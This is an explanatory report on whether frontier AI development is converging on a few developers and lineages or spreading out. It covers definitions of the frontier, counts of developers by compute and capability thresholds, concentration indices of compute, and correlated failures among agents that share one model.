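# Monoculture or diffusion: is frontier AI development converging on one lineage or spreading out?

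## Two accounts of how frontier AI development is structured

Frontier AI development means training the most capable AI systems at a given time. "Frontier" can mean either the highest capability any system has reached or the most computation anyone has used to train one, and careful forecasters state which they mean. A fairly small number of organisations do this work, most of them in the United States and China. Forecasters disagree about whether that number will shrink or grow, and about how similar the organisations' systems are.

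The monoculture account expects frontier AI to come from one developer, or from systems so closely related that they count as one lineage, meaning that they descend from the same trained model or from each other's outputs. The diffusion account expects each new capability to reach many independent developers soon after the first one has it. (The name has nothing to do with the "diffusion models" that generate images.)

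The monoculture account predicts that the number of frontier developers will fall towards one, or at least that fewer will train their own models. It also predicts that the leader's lead will lengthen and that systems will share origins and weaknesses. The diffusion account predicts that there will be many developers, with newcomers replacing those that drop out. On this account, the lead will stay at a matter of months, and systems will have separate origins and different weaknesses. Some of an account's predictions could hold while others fail. For example, five companies could be within weeks of each other and sell essentially the same system.

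The economic case for expecting few developers starts with fixed costs. An older essay from INET, the Institute for New Economic Thinking, noted that training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while running it is relatively cheap and one model can serve many industries. The developer with the most customers can therefore have the lowest training cost per customer. The case for diffusion rests on past imitation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that cheaper models with downloadable parameters have matched expensive proprietary ones after a short delay, often less than a year.

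They also think the future of the gap depends on what one measures. Suppose a software engineer checks AI-written code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so cheap models eventually come close enough to expensive ones that the difference hardly matters to her. Another engineer wants the longest coding task a model can finish with a tolerable rate of error. Task length has no such limit, and expensive models keep managing longer tasks. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect concentration in some areas and diffusion in others.

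Estimates of the current gap also vary with the measure used, so supporters of either account can find one to cite. At the start of December 2026, the leading public system was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and the leading downloadable one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind, counting from when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. A few days earlier, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, had reported scores of 65 for Claude and 47 for Kimi on a different index and warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

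### How a frontier system is made

How fast a capability spreads depends partly on what it takes to build a system with that capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first gather and clean data. Then, in pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network. When the network makes mistakes, they adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not adapted to any particular task.

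In post-training, developers adapt the base model to its intended use. They fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Human raters may judge the outputs or, in mathematics and code, a program may check the answers. Developers then combine the model with an interface, filters and tools, and deploy it to the public or only inside the company. Different organisations can carry out different stages, which is one reason developers are hard to count.

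Frontier AI development takes four inputs: compute (chips and the arithmetic they perform), algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into capability), data for the model to learn from, and staff to invent the methods, run the training and judge examples. Pretraining uses mostly compute and data, while post-training uses a good deal of labour. The *Report* puts the cost of assembling the inputs for a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compute is typically the most expensive input, and the vast majority of commercial developers depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for it.

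Spending on chips seems to keep the leader ahead, while better algorithms seem mainly to help others catch up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes leadership at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew there by a factor of nearly 5,000. Better algorithms had their largest effects below the frontier, where they allowed smaller and cheaper models to match existing capabilities. But the paper also finds that part of the gain from algorithms stays with the firm that made it, so diffusion may be slower than people often assume.

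A follower can avoid much of the expense in two ways. One is to start from an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. (A closed model has private weights, though customers may pay to use it.) As Corrigan notes, a developer who starts from open weights can skip pretraining and go directly to fine-tuning.

The other is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can take very few resources. The *Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread capabilities even from closed models. Many observers believe that Chinese developers have relied on it heavily, though several of those developers deny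 this. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026.

Both shortcuts complicate the dispute because they add developers, as the diffusion account predicts, but also tie the newcomers' systems to another developer's, as the monoculture account predicts.

### Two questions in one dispute

Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", by which he means a market in which a few developers produce nearly identical technologies. This combines two claims, that there are few developers and that their systems are alike, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

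Much of the older debate dealt only with how many AI projects would lead. The wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts five views by whether a single AI project could get massively ahead of the rest, but has no column for how similar the projects would be. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo as yes, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano as no, and Eric Drexler as a tentative no.

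A model by Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, shows how the questions come apart. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons with rivals as it can, net of cost. The result for developer $i$ is a list of capability scores, $\theta_i$. The similarity of two developers is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

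$$H_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i, \theta_j)$$

Similarity is 1 when two developers have the same balance of strengths, whatever their overall level, and 0 when they have no strength in common. In one worked example, two developers compete on two skills, and each gets four times as much as its rival from the same effort on its own best skill. The example has an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing course, in which each invests only in its best skill. With the numbers that Raman and colleagues chose, each developer wins two thirds of the comparisons in its own skill and one third in the other. They tie overall, and their similarity is 0.

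The data point the same way, though less starkly. Raman and colleagues used LM Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, and the top of the ranking grew more crowded, but developers kept distinct strengths. These findings cover only capability profiles. Two models can score the same in every category and still get different questions wrong, so a profile doesn't show a system's lineage or its particular errors.

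The number of developers and the similarity of their systems combine in four ways. The clearest case of monoculture is one developer with copies of one system. No single developer controls the whole frontier, but a company creates the same arrangement on a smaller scale when it runs many AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) on one provider's model. Every copy has the same weights, so an input that fools one is likely to fool the others.

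One developer can also make very different systems. Google's Gemini works mainly with language, Veo generates video, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules. The *International AI Safety Report* lists them under three separate types of AI. A flaw in AlphaFold 3 gives little reason to expect the same flaw in Veo. If Google outlasted every rival, the monoculture account would be right about the number of developers but wrong about how similar these systems are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which deals with insurance, counts a provider's use of several model families with different failure modes as a protection. That is less convincing when the families are all language models trained on much the same data.

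The usual example of many developers with near-identical systems is Corrigan's account of the American market, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all concentrated on ever-larger language models. But his evidence is that they share a method, which need not produce the same system. A clearer example would be several companies with separate owners and staff that all distil one leader's model, since their models would be trained on the same model's outputs.

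The strongest version of the diffusion account needs many developers with different kinds of systems. One week in November 2026 looked something like that. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic overtook Google at the top of a general index, Meta released a very cheap model for repetitive tasks, OpenAI restricted a security model to approved customers, and a Google robotics model sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. These are certainly different products, but it is harder to tell from a list of launches whether the models behind them fail differently.

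### Three hard cases

Suppose a thousand companies download one open-weight model and each fine-tunes it, one for legal work, another for radiology. Each company now controls an AI system, but the thousand versions are one lineage, and none of the companies is a frontier-scale developer, because none has trained its own system at or near the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the common origin matters because choices made in training shape the risks of everything built on the model, the developer cannot revise those choices after release, and versions become hard to trace once they spread. For instance, adversarial content in the pretraining data can compromise the model's safety, and every company that builds on the model then starts with that weakness.

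Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, sometimes a great deal, and how much inherited behaviour survives it is an open question. The answer bears on the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that advanced AI systems will be much alike. The thousand versions count as one lineage by definition, but whether they also make the same errors is an empirical question.

In the next case, five rival firms use the same recipe, meaning similar network designs, data and post-training, but each trains its own weights without using the others' outputs. This already describes part of the industry, since most leading models use the transformer design. The five developers have five separate lineages with a common recipe. Calling this a monoculture would assume that systems built from the same recipe fail alike, which is the point in dispute.

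*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents with overlapping training data and similar underlying models may converge on the same strategies without collaborating, which could cause herding in financial markets. In the model of Raman and colleagues, developers with nearly the same methods for turning investment into capability also end up with nearly the same profile, provided that competition between them is stable. If $\epsilon$ is the difference between their methods, the similarity between their profiles falls short of 1 by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$.

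Developers can also get similar results without a common recipe. In another of their examples, the two developers use very different methods and spend on different inputs, but the similarity of the results is still about 0.99999 because both respond to the same scoring. Knowing the developers' recipes is therefore not enough to tell whether their results will be similar. Applying the theory of algorithmic monoculture, which studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, requires evidence about outputs.

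The last hard case is two independently trained systems that run on one cloud. These are two developers and two lineages, but they depend on the same infrastructure. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) observes that the infrastructure behind the model companies is more concentrated than the companies themselves. A cloud outage would stop both systems at once, but it would not make them give the same wrong answer. The difference matters because customers notice an outage immediately and may not notice a shared error for months.

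*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that a few actors who control scarce inputs can set the terms of access and limit entry. Forecasters should therefore treat a shared cloud provider as a reason to expect fewer developers later, rather than counting two systems that use it as one now.

Frontier AI development can look dispersed when counted by developer and concentrated when counted by country. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, uses a standard concentration index that reaches 10,000 when one party holds everything. Production of frontier models scored about 490 by developer in 2025, equivalent to some twenty organisations with equal shares. It scored about 5,539 by country for releases in early 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. Both figures can be right, but the developer figure is the relevant one for questions about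 rivalry between firms, and the country figure is probably the relevant one for questions about a treaty.

### What turns on the answer

The more similar AI systems are, the more likely they are to fail together. Suppose three AI agents check each payment at a bank, and each misses one fraud in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one fraud in a million. But if they all run on one model with a blind spot that covers one fraud in a thousand, all three miss at least one in a thousand, and adding more agents that run on that model doesn't help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) reaches the general result that when agents share one model, the average loss in the worst cases can't fall below a certain level, however many agents there are.

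According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep a backup with a second provider, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80 percent of the market. A backup protects against an outage or a withdrawn model, but it protects against a blind spot in the first provider's model only if the second provider's model doesn't share it.

The more developers there are, the more parties an agreement would have to bind. Fogelson and colleagues note that if frontier-level capability spreads widely, regulation may need either the compliance of many actors or enforcement through hardware. The length of the lead also matters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, because otherwise rivals outside the agreement would pull ahead. In *Why the US May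 Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

Of the four combinations, many developers with near-identical systems would be the worst for anyone who has to manage the risk. An agreement would need many signatures, and the systems would all fail in the same way. With one developer and varied systems, only that developer would have to sign, and the systems would fail in different ways. Simply counting companies would make the worst case look healthy.

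The work therefore begins with the number of developers at the frontier, then covers how unevenly they share compute, revenue and users and how far followers lag behind. These measurements describe the present. Whether the current structure will last depends on the forces that spread capabilities and those that concentrate development among a few developers, so models of both come next. Similarity needs separate tests, first of whether nominally separate systems share a lineage and then of whether they give the same wrong answers. A forecast has to combine the measurements, models and tests.

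## Counting the developers at the frontier

In late 2026, anywhere from one to more than ten developers were at the frontier, depending on how "at the frontier" is defined. Two forecasters can disagree about whether the number is rising only because they define the frontier differently, so a count needs to come with its definition and date.

To count frontier developers, an analyst first chooses a threshold, such as an amount of training compute. The analyst then lists the systems that pass it, groups them by the organisation that trained them, removes any that are adaptations of another system, and records the date of the count.

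Listing the systems takes a lot of work. To compile a list for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, Rahman, Owen and You went through leaderboards and model repositories and searched the web in fifteen languages (*Tracking large-scale AI models*, 2024). Searching the Chinese search engine Baidu for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many models they hadn't known about. They had no way to find models that developers trained but never announced. They also couldn't always tell whether a company's chatbot ran on its own model or on one from OpenAI.

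Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) excludes derivatives by counting only models with their own training run. V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, are one model under this rule because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Amazon's Nova Forge service is harder to classify because it lets customers add their own data early in the training of Amazon's Nova models, so a customer's version is partly a new run. It still seems right to treat that version as a derivative, since the customer depends on Amazon for the rest.

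### Five thresholds

The usual threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, most often $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs). If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the compute. The rule of thumb is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), then by six. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, Amazon's new open-weight model uses 55 billion parameters per token, so it passes $10^{25}$ if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens.

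A relative threshold counts every system within, say, a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It rises with the frontier, but one exceptionally large run can put other developers below it even though their systems haven't changed.

Under a capability threshold, a developer is at the frontier if its best system scores within a set distance of the leader's, regardless of compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is suitable for this because it combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer 7 points below the leader is about six months behind.

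The index has some weaknesses as a way to count frontier developers. Epoch AI refits all the scores together as new results arrive, so a developer near the line can cross it without releasing anything. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. A model that excels in a narrow field can also score low. Developers of open-weight models may tune harder for benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the leader than they are.

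Computing capacity shows which developers could train a frontier system, whether or not they have. When Epoch AI searched for large models in 2025, it began with seven developers that it knew to have enough hardware: ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The finished list included no models from Microsoft but five from Anthropic, which wasn't among the seven. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five top developers, but Epoch chose those five, so it doesn't count every developer above a certain capacity.

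Laws set thresholds too. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including any trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the Act wouldn't cover a model available only in China and may not cover video generators, but could cover a company that modifies someone else's model. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. A count based on these laws therefore depends partly on where a developer sells and how much it earns.

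### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models, from twelve developers, that probably took at least $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Three developers made 19 of them: OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each.

Other thresholds give smaller counts from the same list. The largest run was xAI's Grok-3, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Five developers had a model estimated to have used at least a tenth of that: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Only xAI and Anthropic had an estimate above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Epoch labels Anthropic's "speculative".

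Meta was one of the five only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had announced but was still training. Counting only released systems leaves four developers. But a developer's best public system may not be its best. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that the independent evaluator METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models in autumn 2026.

Epoch's estimates are least certain for the developers that matter most. It rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, but none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so a count limited to the nine would leave out all three companies. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch usually estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that the model's score implies. When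 Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but the method estimated $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which wrongly put it above the threshold. Epoch also couldn't rule out another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold.

Even with perfect estimates, compute would be an imperfect guide to capability. The list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco but not DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's R1 had drawn worldwide attention that January. Efficiency also varies widely between developers and over time. Mint reports Amazon's estimate that Ergo is 19.6 times as compute-efficient on unseen code as the base version of Kimi K2, an older model from Moonshot. Amazon made this measurement itself, but even half that gain would be equivalent to almost ten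 times as much training compute. Reasoning models also use extra compute while they answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

### Why a fixed threshold fills up

Suppose ten developers are ranked by their largest training runs, and each run is half the size of the one above it. The top run is $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so two developers reach $10^{25}$. If everyone's compute then quadruples every year, four developers reach that threshold after one year, six after two and all ten after four. The count rises because the threshold is fixed while everyone's compute grows, even though nobody has entered the field or gained on a rival.

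Something similar has happened at lower compute thresholds. Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP in April 2024, with another 86 possible. About a year later, Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more. Better searching may explain part of the increase, but the compute used in the largest training runs was also growing four- or fivefold a year.

Kumar and Manning forecast how far the same process will go at higher thresholds. They project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. They assign 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. If $M$ is the year's largest run, the share of training compute that goes to models of size $m$ or smaller is

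$$F(m) = \left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^k$$

where $k$ has been between about 0.9 and 1.1 in the past. With $k = 1$, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90 percent of the compute. To fix the size of the largest run, Kumar and Manning assume that it usually takes between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training compute. They then draw models at random until the compute runs out, and repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.

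| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above $10^{26}$ FLOP, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above $10^{27}$ FLOP, running total | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

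The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Kumar and Manning tested their model on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true number fell inside its interval. The test offers limited support because they had fitted the model to data that included those years, and some intervals were very wide. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2023, the interval was 5 to 35 and the true number was 11.

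The bottom row stays flat while the others climb. It would be natural to conclude that the frontier will stay about as crowded as it is now, but the flatness follows from an assumption. Let $s$ be the largest run's share of the year's training compute, so that the total is $M/s$. With $k = 1$, that total is spread evenly over model sizes up to $M$. Dividing the compute at each size by the size gives the number of models there, and adding these up from $M/10$ to $M$ gives

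$$N \approx \frac{\ln 10}{s} \approx \frac{2.3}{s}$$

Kumar and Manning draw $s$ from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, with a middle value of about 16 percent, which gives about 15 models each year. Whether the frontier is concentrating is largely a question of whether $s$ will rise, and their forecast can't be used to tell because the range is fixed. Past values of $s$ lean towards diffusion, falling from 46 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 10 percent in 2024, but they fluctuate from year to year.

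Epoch AI used a different method and projected similar totals, with about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its projection depends partly on how many models each year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For 2030, it assumes 11 such models in the median scenario, 3 if only one or two developers keep up the spending, and 56 if investment spreads widely. This range is consistent with both monoculture and diffusion.

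Neither forecast includes the number of developers, which Epoch lists as future work. At the June 2025 ratio of nearly three models per developer, 15 new models a year would mean five or six developers. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio is based on several years of releases.

### The field in late 2026

The next table lists developers that train their own leading systems, as of early December 2026. It draws on several tests, and scores from different tests can't be compared.

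Anthropic's ECI score comes from Globaia. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* scores models on professional work using Elo ratings, as in chess. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page gives results for a spreadsheet test called GDP.xlsx and for other tests, including one that covers several developers missing elsewhere. OpenAI and Amazon produced their own figures, which are reported in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, and Shivam (2026), *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The lag for Z.ai comes from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

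| Developer | Recent system | Score | Distance from the leader or a named rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174, ECI | Leader |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, Agents' Last Exam | Not comparable |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3%, GDP.xlsx | 8 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder | 1857, GDPval-AA | 9 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
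| SpaceX, formerly xAI (US) | Grok 4.7 | 12.2%, Surge AI test | Level with Kimi K3 |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 65.4, Amazon's FMR-Bench | Behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856, GDPval-AA | 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 9.4%, Surge AI test | 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity |
| Tencent (China) | Hy4 Preview | 15.6%, Surge AI test | 3.4 points ahead of Kimi K3 |
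| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | 13.9%, Surge AI test | 1.7 points ahead of Kimi K3 |

If training its own leading system is enough to put a developer at the frontier, there are at least ten. The number is probably higher, because Epoch refers to six leading Chinese firms and the table has only three. At least eleven developers had passed a fixed threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP by June 2025, including seven in the table and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia.

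Counting only developers above a capability threshold cuts the number sharply. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, only Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had a system within 25 points of the top. The gaps between those three are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 25 points either way. A 10-point lead in Elo means winning about 51 percent of comparisons, so the three are practically level. But Moonshot's place at the frontier depends on the measure, because Tom's Hardware reported a much wider gap on a general index, which would put Moonshot well outside any narrow threshold.

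Only Anthropic meets the strictest threshold, which is having the highest ECI score. That is a poor basis for predicting a monoculture, because the leader changes so often. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023 and that the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. Globaia counts 12 times when the record passed from one developer to another. For forecasting who can lead, a better count includes every developer that has held the record in the past year or two.

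None of these counts can show whether the developers are independent. Ten developers could be ten independent efforts, or one leader and nine imitators who would probably slow down if the leader did.

### Entries, exits and mergers

Whether a developer has entered the field also depends on the threshold. Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Mint describes it as the company's first frontier-class model with downloadable weights. But a year earlier Amazon had released its own Nova 2 family, and its chief executive had put model and chip development under one manager (*Andy Jassy makes Amazon leadership announcement*). If training large models is enough, Amazon was already in the field before Ergo.

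Ergo may be capable enough to count as a frontier model, but the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from Amazon. Shivam reports that Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's internal software test but trailed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi beat Ergo on three other coding benchmarks. An outside test of Ergo would be stronger evidence than any of these results.

Meta left the frontier and later returned under the relative threshold, but Llama 3.1-405B kept it above the absolute threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP the whole time. In June 2025 that model, Meta's largest release, had less than a tenth of Grok-3's training compute, so it failed the relative threshold. By October 2026 Meta's Muse Wonder was practically level with the leader on professional work.

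Mergers reduce the count only when both parties are already in it. Google's AI teams and DeepMind had both trained large models before they merged in April 2023, so two developers became one. SpaceX's absorption of xAI changed who pays for the training runs but left the count unchanged, because SpaceX had not been a frontier developer.

Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. By late 2026 SpaceX owned xAI. Inflection had already stopped competing because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Mistral still trains its own models, and Mistral Large 4 scored slightly above Grok 4.7 on the Surge AI test. This is weak evidence that Mistral has kept up with the leaders, because it comes from one data vendor's test on which all these systems scored below 16 percent.

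Epoch's list of 33 still included Inflection's two models more than a year after most of the company's staff had left. Running totals add new developers but never remove inactive ones, so they will favour the diffusion account even if developers are dropping out. A fairer count would include only developers that released a qualifying system in the past twelve months.

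## Measuring how evenly compute, revenue and use are divided

A headcount gives a developer with a tenth of the leader's resources the same weight as the leader. To allow for size, an analyst can work out each developer's share of some total, such as computing capacity, and combine the shares into a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). This is the index on which production of frontier models scored about 490 by developer. If $s_i$ is developer $i$'s share, written as a fraction, then

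$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \sum_i s_i^2 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{\text{HHI}}$$

The effective number of developers, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same HHI. Five developers with 20 percent each have an HHI of 2,000 and an effective number of 5. If one of the five has 80 percent and the others have 5 percent each, the HHI rises to 6,500 and the effective number falls to about 1.5.

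The effective number also depends less than the headcount on which developers the analyst counts as frontier. Adding a sixth developer with 1 percent of the total to five equal ones raises the headcount from 5 to 6, but the effective number only from 5 to 5.1.

### Compute among five developers

Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity five leading American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

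| Developer | Median H100e (90% interval) | Share of the five | Contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 10.0% | 101 |

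The contributions add up to an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal developers. Compute was therefore spread fairly evenly among the five.

Even with these wide intervals, the HHI stays between about 2,060, if the five developers are as equal as the intervals allow, and about 2,810, if they are as unequal as possible. Those values are equivalent to 4.9 and 3.6 equal developers. The higher HHI is very unlikely because it would require DeepMind to be at the top of its interval and all the others at the bottom. The estimates are much less useful for identifying the leader, since DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

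Some errors have little or no effect on the HHI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its estimates for different companies can share an error because they start from the same estimate of total chip sales. If that total is too high, every company's compute is overestimated by a similar proportion, and the shares stay about the same.

Errors in the estimate for a single developer matter more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed its own electrical capacity, but that the main evidence for Anthropic is a memo OpenAI wrote for investors about its rival. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had 42 percent of OpenAI's compute, the HHI would rise to about 2,320, which is still a small change. For Google and Meta, Epoch had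 to guess roughly how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI instead of advertising, recommendations or cloud customers. DeepMind's share of Google's running chips could be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent.

A bigger problem is that the table has no Chinese developers. Leaving out smaller developers makes the field look more concentrated than it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. If six Chinese developers had split all of it equally, the HHI for all eleven developers would be about 1,670, equivalent to six equal developers. Some of those chips surely did other work, so this calculation overstates the number of equal developers. But the estimate also excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent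 abroad, which has the opposite effect. The table also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch doesn't know how much compute their own AI teams use.

### Changing the denominator

The five developers' shares add up to 100 percent because the calculation leaves out everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used about 38 percent of them. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the five used about half. Epoch tentatively concludes that they probably used less than half.

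The rest probably went to smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for video, biology and robotics. If that compute is divided among many small users, the HHI for all AI compute is about 325, the same as if about 31 users had equal shares. Some of these users run systems that don't compete with Claude, such as advertising systems, so the figure isn't evidence of 31 frontier developers. But either newcomers or the current leaders could rent that compute.

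Epoch gives a simple illustration of what happens if the leaders do. OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them. Their compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. After $t$ years, their share is

$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The share of *new* compute that they need rises faster. If the world total starts at 1, it grows by 2 in the first year. The leaders go from 0.2 to 0.8, so they take 0.6 of the 2 added, or 30 percent. Repeating the calculation for later years gives the last column.

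| Year | Leaders' share of all compute | Leaders' share of compute added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The two leaders pass 80 percent just before the end of the fifth year. They would need more compute than the world has before the end of the sixth, so the trend must end by then.

So far it seems to be holding. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the two companies are taking about 30 percent of new compute in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent in 2027. This is close to the first two rows. He expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, slightly sooner than in Epoch's illustration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per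 year* (You, 2026) finds that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Chips also get cheaper for the same performance, so compute is probably growing somewhat faster than spending.

However, the result depends heavily on the two growth rates. The leaders' share after five years is 43 percent if they grow 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, and stays at 20 percent if they grow only as fast as the world. World growth could also be faster than Epoch AI assumed. It reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

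Limited supply is the most obvious thing that could break the trend. Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the world total grows nearly as fast. Epoch estimates that investment would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

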